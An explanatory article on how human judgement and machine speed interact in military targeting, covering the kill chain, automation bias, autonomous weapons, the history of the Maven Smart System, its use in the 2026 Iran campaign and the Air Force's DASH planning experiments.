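# Human judgement and machine speed in military decision-making

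## What do judgement and machine speed mean in a military decision?

Military studies, ethics and law examine how people decide on the use of force when machines work faster than people can assess their output. Judgement means deciding what matters and what to do in a particular case, where no rule settles the answer. Machine speed means that each action comes too soon for people to assess, or that there are too many outputs for them to check. Air and missile defence crews have faced this problem for decades. It now also affects routine decisions about what to bomb, because armed forces use software to search sensor feeds, propose targets and plan strikes.

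In the United States, the subject became a public dispute in 2026. In April, the Department of Defense approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report on internal documents, relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. That spring, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured senators that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," KTVZ reported. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right, depending on what the human still has to decide. The easiest way to see this is to follow one strike.

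### One strike, step by step

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. American forces usually count six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the list to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that his service would soon be able to find and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. The strike below is invented, but the work at each step follows the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

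Suppose rockets keep hitting an airfield, and a commander orders drones to watch the farmland the rockets seem to come from. On the second morning, a drone's camera passes over a flatbed truck parked beside a barn, with a rack of long tubes on its back. A farmhouse is forty metres away.

Before the *find* step begins, the commander has already picked the area and ranked launchers above other targets. Software can then search the video and alert an analyst when something in a frame resembles a launcher. This was an early task of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. Palantir builds that system, which is now the US military's main software for combining intelligence, nominating targets and planning strikes. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House committee that the volume of footage, the repetition and the effects of human fatigue made the task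 ideal for machine learning. The step ends with a target nomination, which is a proposal to make a person, object or place a target, before anyone approves an attack.

To *fix* the target, staff confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to hit it. Software can match the video with radar and intercepted radio traffic, then produce a label, a confidence level and a position, such as "rocket launcher, 91 per cent" with coordinates. It can also estimate how long the truck will stay. A person decides whether to pull a second drone off another job for a better look, and whether the evidence amounts to a positive identification. The tubes are visible from the air, but the rack might hold irrigation pipe. The U.S. Air Force concedes that working out what a target does, as opposed to what it looks like, can involve a good deal of speculation.

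Software does most of the *track* step, following the truck from frame to frame and handing it from one sensor to the next. But if the truck goes behind the barn and a truck comes out on the other side, somebody has to decide whether it is the same one. If they can't tell, they go back to the *fix* step, or even to the *find* step.

Most of the human work happens in the *target* step. Staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon, check the site against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, and get approval. The Air Force warns that this can be the longest step. Software can do much of this work. It can compare the coordinates with the list, model the blast, estimate how many people are in the farmhouse at ten in the morning, and rank the aircraft within reach. It can't decide whether destroying one launcher is worth a one-in-five chance of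 killing a family, or whether to wait until the truck moves off and risk another salvo. An officer with authority to approve the attack has to decide that. The officer may sit well below the top commander, since the Air Force advises delegating the authority to whichever headquarters has the best information about events.

To *engage*, staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's crew, who must receive and understand it. Software guides the missile. The crew may have a few seconds to call off the attack if a child walks out of the barn.

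Last, staff *assess* whether the strike had the effect they wanted and whether to strike again. Software can compare pictures from before and after and report that the truck is gone, but a person has to think to ask whether it was a launcher. If nobody asks and the truck was only carrying pipe, the strike is recorded as a success, and that error may enter the data engineers use to train the next model.

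The truck is what the Air Force calls a dynamic target, one that staff identified too late to include in the plan. Deliberate targets, such as a bridge on tomorrow's list, need the same kinds of checks but allow more time. Dynamic targeting may have to finish within minutes, and the Air Force suggests running steps at the same time. An officer may then weigh the danger to the farmhouse while colleagues are still working out what the truck is.

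### Prediction and judgement

The software mostly contributed predictions to this strike, which means it filled in missing information from data. The 91 per cent figure and the estimate of how many people are at home are both predictions. Each has a right answer, even if nobody learns it in time, and a better model would come closer to it.

Whether 91 per cent is *enough* is a matter of judgement. It depends on how much damage the next salvo would do, who lives in the farmhouse, what else the force could try, and how much weight each of these deserves. Two careful officers could disagree about whether the same number is enough, and more data might not settle it. Philosophers have long disputed what judgement consists of and whether calculation could ever replace it. In practice, calculation and judgement can be hard to separate. An engineer who sets the software to alert analysts only above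 80 per cent has judged, months before the strike and far from it, how many missed launchers the force can accept.

The law of war makes a similar distinction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has told the United Nations that machines may carry out certain technical tasks, but people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful. It adds that well-designed software, properly used, may help reduce harm to civilians.

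Soldiers often describe the same events with a different model, the OODA loop of the American colonel John Boyd, in which each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. The drone crew observes the truck, orients by fitting it into what they know of the rocket attacks, decides to strike, and acts. The launcher's crew, if that is what they are, have their own loop, in which they fire, expect a reply and drive away. Tempo is the rate at which one side decides and acts relative to the other. Forces buy decision software in large part because they hope to gain tempo, though whether a faster loop wins wars is contested. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that this software mainly serves the observe and orient steps, and then the decide step by ranking courses of action.

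### Too fast and too many

When a missile is coming in, the time left before impact may be shorter than the time a person needs to understand what the screen shows. The American Patriot air-defence system therefore has two modes, described in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025). In manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at the target that the system has detected and selected. In auto-fire mode, the system fires by itself. Adding officers doesn't help when there are only seconds to decide, because a group can't assess a target faster than one officer can.

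A machine can also produce more outputs than a person can check, even when the person is well able to assess any one of them. Suppose software nominates 480 trucks a day and an officer needs twenty minutes to check one properly. The officer can check 24 in an eight-hour shift. Checking all 480 alone would leave one minute for each, so the force would need twenty officers to give every truck the full twenty minutes.

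These problems call for different remedies. When a system acts too fast for people to judge each action, they have to judge beforehand, when they decide where, when and against what to switch it on. The ICRC (2022) asks states to limit the types of target that autonomous weapons may attack, how long they may operate, over what area and on what scale, and to keep them away from civilians. It also asks that people supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time. When a system produces more outputs than people can properly review, a force can add reviewers, nominate fewer targets, or sort the list so that trucks beside houses get more than a minute of review. It can also give reviewers the evidence along with the label, since the danger, as Blanchard and Bruun argue, depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

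A remedy for the speed of decisions may not help with their number, and vice versa. An off switch is of little use in an engagement that lasts four seconds, and a time limit on a weapon does not help the officer with 480 trucks. A force sometimes faces both problems at once, for instance when each of those trucks may drive away within 15 minutes. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* lists the pace and scale of warfare together as concerns.

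### Who, or what, selects the target

Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons both recur in these arguments. A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The weapon can be simple, and some writers include landmines. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably qualifies too.

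Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farm truck for a launcher attacks the truck unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system has no effect until a person believes it and acts on it. They also warn against treating these as fixed kinds of machine, and the Patriot is an example, since its crew can switch it from one kind to the other by changing the mode. How much a system does alone depends as much on rules as on engineering. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can by some accounts carry out a whole mission alone, yet its operators must reportedly approve each attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

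That Altius operator is *in* the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action. A Patriot crew in auto-fire mode is *on* the loop, meaning that they can only intervene to stop the system. A person is *out of* the loop when they have no part in the action once it has begun. Russia's V2U attack drone is an example, if Ukrainian intelligence is right that it can pick and attack targets without an operator.

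As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, American policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, including those that an operator only supervises (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise what the U.S. Department of Defense calls "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." American diplomats have said that they left "appropriate" vague on purpose, because the right level changes with the circumstances. Some diplomats and scholars prefer a different standard, meaningful human control, under which people must have enough understanding, time and power over a system for its use of force to count as their own.

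The directive may change, since President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it within 90 days, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. It covers weapons, but members of the House Armed Services Committee want to extend it to the software that helps select targets and plan missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, and one analyst called that a "big change."

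### Approving without deciding

The gap matters because a person can be in the loop and still have very little to decide. In the example of the officer with 480 trucks, software had picked the truck by the barn out of thousands of frames, labelled it and placed it above other candidates before it reached the officer's screen. If an earlier frame showed two men unloading pipe, the officer may never see it. The officer still makes the formal decision and can say no, but has only a label and a number to go on, and a minute to decide. Blanchard and Bruun call a person in this position a "passive approver." Wood and colleagues think the danger is greater with software that nominates targets than with software that only processes intelligence, because nomination lets people hand over the morally weighty choice of whom or what to attack.

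American commanders say that AI can support the kill chain without controlling it, as one of them does in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. They have a point, because a quick approval can still involve real judgement. If analysts have watched a launcher fire from an open field, a minute may be enough to decide. Whether the officer could have found a mistake matters more than how long the approval took, but the approval itself doesn't show this.

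Officers can also trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. An officer who approves the strike on the pipe truck because the screen reads "launcher", even though the pipes are in plain view, makes an error of commission. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it deserves to be believed. For example, the software correctly marks the truck as civilian, but the officer overrules it because it was wrong about a tractor last week. Experiments have tried to measure how common each fault is among soldiers and civilians.

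Neither people nor machines can be assumed to be safe. People tire, lose concentration over hours of video and guess badly under stress. Machines don't tire, and Stanley says advanced AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone. But machines fail where a person would not, for example when the terrain differs from what their designers expected, and the result can look normal. AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs, as Kahn and colleagues note, and some are discovered only after serious harm. A model may also repeat an error more widely than a tired analyst would, for example by mistaking irrigation pipe for rocket tubes on every farm in a district.

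The analyst and the software make different errors, so each could in principle catch the other's. The analyst knows that it is planting season, and the software detects the launcher that the analyst scrolled past at four in the morning. But catching an error takes time, because somebody has to open the original video, or read the machine's warning and take it seriously. Haste leaves less time for this. Wood and colleagues expect that as combat speeds up, forces will come to see the human as a bottleneck and feel pressure to reduce human input. Delay can also get people killed, if the truck is a launcher and the airfield is full of people.

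If software saves twenty minutes in finding the truck, the officer can use them to think about the farmhouse, or the force can use them on the next truck.

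## How did war come to be run through machines?

Armed forces automated the kill chain one task at a time, usually after an enemy weapon or their own sensors had outpaced the people doing the work. Warships carried mechanical gunnery calculators before the First World War. By the Second World War, bombers flew so fast that gunners on land needed calculators too.

### Aiming and plotting

A heavy anti-aircraft shell could take twenty seconds to reach a bomber, which flew about two kilometres in that time, so the crew had to aim at where the bomber would be when the shell arrived. Armies used a mechanical computer called a predictor to calculate that point while soldiers kept its telescopes on the target. Some early American models needed several more soldiers to turn handwheels and match pointers on dials, so people still did part of the calculation by hand. By 1944 radar could follow the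 aircraft, and an electronic predictor from Bell Laboratories aimed the guns.

That summer Britain moved its guns to the coast to meet the V-1, Germany's pilotless flying bomb. In the first week after the move, the guns shot down 17 per cent of the bombs that entered the gun belt. By the last week of August they were shooting down 74 per cent, helped by new fuses that sensed when a shell was near its target.

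Gun predictors assumed that a target would fly straight, as the V-1 did, but pilots under fire swerve. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to predict the swerve. They reasoned that a frightened pilot in a heavy aircraft does not move at random, so the aircraft's past track helps predict its future one. In modern notation, their method estimated the position *h* seconds ahead as a weighted sum of past positions, x̂(t + h) = Σ wᵢ x(t − i), and chose the weights *w* that minimized the average squared error, (x − x̂)². On recorded flights it did little better than a simpler Bell method, and the army never fielded it. Wiener later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and by 1960 he was warning about machines that act too fast for people to correct them.

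Plotting was the next task to move to machines. During the Battle of Britain, plotters pushed counters across a map table as reports came in by telephone, and controllers directed the fighters by radio. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American planners doubted that people could plot a large raid by jet bombers in time, and a single bomber that got through could now destroy a city. From 1958 the US Air Force opened the computer centres of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. The computers received radar data over telephone lines and drew the tracks on screens. Operators selected a blip with a light gun, checked it against flight plans to decide whether it was hostile, and chose what to send against it. The computer worked out the interception and could steer a fighter there through its autopilot. SAGE never faced a Soviet raid, and it could not stop the ballistic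 missiles that soon became the greater threat.

### The sensor barrier in Laos

After building SAGE to watch for aircraft in open sky, the Americans tried to find trucks under jungle during the Vietnam War. From 1967, in Operation Igloo White, aircraft dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to pick up the noise and vibration of traffic. Some of the sensors were disguised as plants. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where computers helped analysts work out a convoy's position and speed from the order and timing of sensor activations. Staff passed this information to strike aircraft. In some attacks, the aircraft's computer released the bombs at a point on the map without the crew ever seeing a truck.

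Machines had taken over much of the *find* step because no army could post enough scouts along the trail. The weak step was *assess*. In 1971 Senate staff reported that the air force claimed to have hit more trucks in a year than American embassy officials believed North Vietnam had. The North Vietnamese reportedly also fooled the sensors with recordings of truck engines. But the generals had confidence in the idea. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the army's chief of staff, predicted that enemies would soon be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously", almost thirty years before Fogleman made much the same forecast for the air force.

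### Automatic fire

In these systems a person still ordered each attack, or at least sent the aircraft. Missiles ended this for some kinds of defence. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-built missiles, and navies began to plan for missiles that skim the waves. A missile flying just below the speed of sound that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away reaches the ship in about 80 seconds.

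The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, for close-range defence since 1980. In automatic mode, it searches, picks a target, fires and checks for a hit without human input. Aegis, which went to sea in 1983, links a powerful radar to a ship's missiles and can track more than a hundred objects at once. Its crew can set rules in advance for which tracks count as threats and let the system fire on them without a further order. The army's Patriot, which also has an automatic firing mode, followed within a few years.

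These modes gave the machine the decision to fire at a particular object. Crews using Aegis and Patriot later shot down aircraft they should have spared, but armed forces kept the automatic modes because a fast missile may kill a crew that waits to assess it.

### Networks and too much video

In a 1998 article, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka named the next stage "network-centric warfare". They argued that a force that connected its sensors, commanders and weapons would act faster than one that relied on each unit's own view. In this stage, machines took over carrying information, which liaison officers and radio operators had done by hand and voice.

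The networks delivered more information than their users could handle. In the campaign against insurgents after 2003, American special operations forces built a task force in which intelligence agencies shared what they had. As raids rose to three hundred a month, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, captured documents, hard drives and phones came in faster than the staff could manage, along with growing amounts of drone video. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone watching the footage. The think tank CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, recalled that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing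 it.

Cukor proposed having AI look at the video first. According to Lawfare, a start-up trained a model for $120,000 on unclassified drone footage, and the model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The crude demonstration persuaded the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, who approved Project Maven in April 2017 and had algorithms in the field by the end of that year. At the time, analysts commonly watched video for sixteen hours a day, Stanley told Congress. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

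### How the Maven Smart System works

Project Maven began with models that recognise objects. The Maven Smart System joins those models to nearly everything else a targeting staff uses.

In 2024 the version of the software at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many of the sensors store data in their own formats. The software translates these into a common format, so that a launcher seen by a drone and picked up by radar can appear as one object.

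The result is a shared live map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, while blue boxes show friendly forces and places on the no-strike list. Analysts can confirm or reject each label, and they no longer have to carry detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

Staff then move from the map to nominating targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how a commander can ask for a list of, say, radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, which the software ranks by strategic importance. For the software to rank them, somebody first had to judge how much a radar station matters compared with a missile battery.

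Once an officer picks a target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. It can also suggest munitions and a line of attack. The officer chooses an option and orders the strike from the same screen. Afterwards the sensors show the site again, the software goes through the damage reports, and it can produce a new target list within minutes.

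Because this process includes human checks, CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That depends on whether analysts have time to use those checks, which the software's design can't determine.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted measure of how many staff Maven saves comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco reports that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about twenty people, matched the performance of the cell of more than two thousand that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American history.

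Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The corps reached its result in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets, where a wrong choice would not kill civilians. Probasco leaves out details of the software because it is in operational use. She also does not quantify the comparison, so it is unclear whether the two cells matched in number of targets, speed or accuracy. The count of twenty people excludes those at the companies, at least 21 of them, that had worked on the system.

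The comparison is good evidence that software can take over most of the work of collecting, sorting and passing on data, which kept many of the two thousand busy, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the decisions. Army leaders hoped to go further and make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of twenty people did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

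An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplied Maven's computer-vision models, gave the journalist Katrina Manson another estimate, that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and large language models had made it five times faster again. No published test supports this estimate.

### Claude and the war with Iran

The language model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the model became part of Maven. A language model lets analysts ask the system questions in ordinary English. According to a former technology chief of the programme, such models can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models, look for patterns over time, and help analysts work out what an enemy intends and how to respond.

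News reports sometimes called the whole system "Claude-based", but Defense One (2026) objected that Claude was one component of a much larger system. The distinction matters for tracing errors. If a vision model mistakes pipes for rocket tubes, a language model that later summarises the detections may repeat the mistake without having caused it.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The pace later in the campaign is a better guide to machine speed than the first-day total, because staff can prepare deliberate targets long before a war. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, Al-Monitor (2026) reported, citing CSIS.

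On 8 April the White House said that more than 13,000 targets had been struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to Klare, these included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 in the industrial base. The White House called all 13,000 legitimate military targets. *The New York Times* and others reported the destruction of civilian buildings, and a school in the town of Minab was hit on the first day.

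Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling those strikes and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims may be true, since software can match a weapon to a target in seconds while staff still need hours to coordinate many strikes. But he did not define either interval, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor asked about Maven's performance in the war. The official strike totals do not show how many targets came from Maven's lists or how many of its nominations officers rejected.

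Claude's part in Maven was short. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out early in 2026 over limits on the model's use. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. In October the BBC also reported that the Pentagon was ending its use of Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, carried in Prensa Libre, 2026).

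### Ukraine and China

Ukraine built comparable tools with far less money, and volunteers did much of the work. After Russia's first invasion in 2014, they wrote Kropyva, a tablet app that artillery crews use to map targets and calculate their aim. GIS Arta, from the same years, takes a target's position from a drone crew or a scout and assigns it to guns within range, much as a taxi app matches passengers with drivers. It reportedly cut the wait for fire from about twenty minutes to a minute or two. Delta, the tool most like Maven, puts drone video, satellite images and reports from soldiers and civilians on one shared map. The defence ministry formally adopted it in 2023.

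Jamming led militaries to give machines another task, guiding drones in the final stage of an attack. A pilot steers a small attack drone by video, and Russian jammers tend to cut the link in the last few hundred metres. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone on course until impact. The analyst Kateryna Bondar reported in 2025 that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Because the pilot picks the target, such a drone doesn't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But once the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

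Outsiders know much less about China, whose forces have not fought a major war since 1979. Its 2019 defence white paper described warfare as moving towards "intelligentised" forms. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would help search a network of sensors for weak points in an opponent's forces for commanders to strike. Procurement notices show the Chinese military seeking software for target recognition and decision support. China's intentions and purchases are therefore fairly clear, but it has fought no equivalent of the Iran campaign from which outsiders could judge how the systems perform or how much officers rely on them.

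### An "AI-first" force

American policy turned strongly towards speed in 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, published a memo of 9 January in which Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". "Speed wins," he wrote, and he told his staff to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. One of the memo's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, so an officer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to start again with its successor a few months later.

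Maven has spread quickly since then. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland has since signed its own contract, as reported in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

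The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress has not yet authorised it.

### The work left to people

In an American strike planned with Maven, people still decide what the campaign is for, which kinds of target matter most and which places are off limits. Analysts check Maven's labels. Officers choose from the ranked targets and weapons, weigh the likely harm to civilians, approve the attack and give the order. In Ukraine, a pilot still picks the target for a drone with terminal guidance. The main exception is air and missile defence in automatic mode.

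People also maintain what the software depends on. They update the maps and the no-strike list, and outdated intelligence appears to have contributed to the strike in Minab. They also have to notice when a model stops working well. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one of their algorithms had begun to perform worse as the weather changed. It was still producing detections, but the soldiers noticed the decline and asked the developers to correct it.

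## Does deciding faster win wars?

People still approve most strikes, and approval takes time. Whether that time is worth taking depends on what happens in the meantime. The crew of a ship under attack has almost no time. Suppose a missile flies at 700 metres a second, roughly twice the speed of sound, and the ship's radar first detects it 20 kilometres away. It will hit in about 29 seconds (20,000 ÷ 700). Say the radar needs five seconds to confirm the track, the ship's interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and the captain wants to stop the missile at least three kilometres out. The interceptor then has to launch about 21 seconds after the first detection, leaving the crew about 16 seconds to decide. If the captain also wants two seconds to see whether the first shot missed, and time to fire again, the crew has about eight.

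Even a perfect decision comes too late to help that ship if it takes thirty seconds. A machine that is usually right can therefore do better than a person who is always right but late. Advocates of faster decisions think much more of war is becoming like this.

### Getting inside the opponent's loop

Advocates of faster decisions usually cite Boyd, a fighter pilot who became a theorist. In a dogfight, a pilot who turns again before the opponent has responded to the last turn leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has passed. Boyd thought whole armies could do this to each other. If one headquarters takes two hours to go round the OODA loop and its opponent takes six, the faster side will have moved three times by the time the slower side's orders take effect. Those orders may have suited what the staff saw that morning, but they now send units to the wrong place. The units' reports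 stop making sense, and officers begin to distrust them. Boyd expected such an army to collapse before the enemy had destroyed much of it.

In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Paul Scharre says that when one side changes the battlefield faster than its opponent can react, the opponent is left responding to what happened six hours ago. Scharre is a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He gives the example of the 2003 advance on Baghdad, when American bombing disrupted the Iraqi command while the ground forces moved quickly.

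John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, then head of the AI company SparkCognition, took the argument to its limit in "On Hyperwar", an article for the US Naval Institute's magazine (reported in C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict*, 2017). In a later book, they define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. People set broad aims, and machines make the thousands of decisions that follow.

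Part of their case is that people can make only so many decisions before they need rest, whereas a force can copy software onto as many cheap computers as it likes. The stronger part is about massing. A small force can beat a large one if it concentrates at a single point and finishes before help arrives. Software that coordinates many sensors and weapons at once could let it do this, scatter, and do it again somewhere else. According to NSI's summary of a talk by the two men, they also warned that America's adversaries were already investing heavily, and that if the United States lagged behind, it would decide more slowly, suffer more surprises and hit its targets less accurately. Husain's company sold AI, which is a reason to be careful with the forecast but doesn't refute the argument about massing. By 2021 the pair were also calling for safer and more explainable systems (Allen and Hussein,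 2021, *AI Will Change War*).

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) describes thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) who reached a similar idea. They foresee a "singularity", the point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with combat. Commanders would keep final authority but take no part in individual decisions. Kania traces much of the enthusiasm to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and PLA strategists concluded that a machine might plan a battle too. Unlike commanders in a war, however, Go players can see the whole board and cannot change the rules. Other PLA writers warned that AI was not "all powerful", and Kania found no agreed theory. Because the PLA tends to keep decisions at the top, its generals might trust software more than they trust junior officers, or they might refuse to hand control to either.

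The newest version of the argument is that the person at the *decide* step now holds a force back. This claim is almost bound to arise once software speeds up the other steps. If a strike takes 80 minutes and an officer spends 20 of them deciding, the decision takes up a quarter of the time. If software then cuts the other 60 minutes to one, the same 20 minutes make up 95 per cent of the total, and any large further gain has to come from them. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the Air Force's experiments with planning software, told SIGNAL Media that a human would always make the final decision, and that the options in front of that human were multiplying "faster and faster".

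### The DASH experiments

The most quoted figures on machine speed in planning come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments the US Air Force has run in Las Vegas since April 2025. Software teams get a week or two to build a planning tool, and the Air Force compares each tool's results with those of military staff working unaided.

In the first round, American and Canadian battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, had to identify the actions they could take towards each object in a simulated battle, from attack to rescue. They used their usual tools first and then, in similar scenarios, the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that decisions came seven times faster with the software and that the machines made about as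 many errors as people. Some of the gain may be due to practice, because the unaided phase came first.

The second round matched weapons to targets. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and software produced ten in about eight seconds. But one of the programme's generals said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It says the software was about as accurate as people, and that one small change would have raised a tool's validity from 70 per cent to more than 90. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer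 who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read one company's output.

Staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took part in the third round, in September 2025, along with six companies and a team of the Air Force's own programmers. They had to draw up full courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship adrift at sea. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software was up to 90 per cent faster than the staff, who typically took about 19 minutes. He also reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the staff's.

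Henley doesn't define "valid", or say who marked the plans or how many they marked. The nearest thing to a definition comes from the first round, when the software had to find actions that were "possible, permissible, and desirable" within limits such as the rules of engagement. On that reading, a valid plan is one that the aircraft could fly, that the rules allowed and that served the commander's aims. Checking that a plan is possible is mostly a matter of prediction. Judgement is needed to decide whether it is desirable, but the organisers had already done some of that judging by writing down what the commander wanted.

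Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose staff trained mostly in air operations and gave them an hour to solve problems that also involved other services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages to read beforehand, which used unclassified approximations instead of the real performance data that the staff knew. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered what they had read, a problem the software did not have. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and text so that its program could process them. In addition, the comparison was between the best of several tools and typical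 human plans, and it would have been fairer to compare that tool with the best human team.

The result still matters, because wars confront staff with unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and a tool that retains everything would help them. But the experiment didn't go beyond planning. Drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for use. The organisers added weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The published results don't show whether staff could pick out the invalid plans, or whether the side with the faster plans would have won. At the second round's rate of 6,000 solutions an hour, even a tool that was 97 per cent valid would produce 180 invalid ones an hour.

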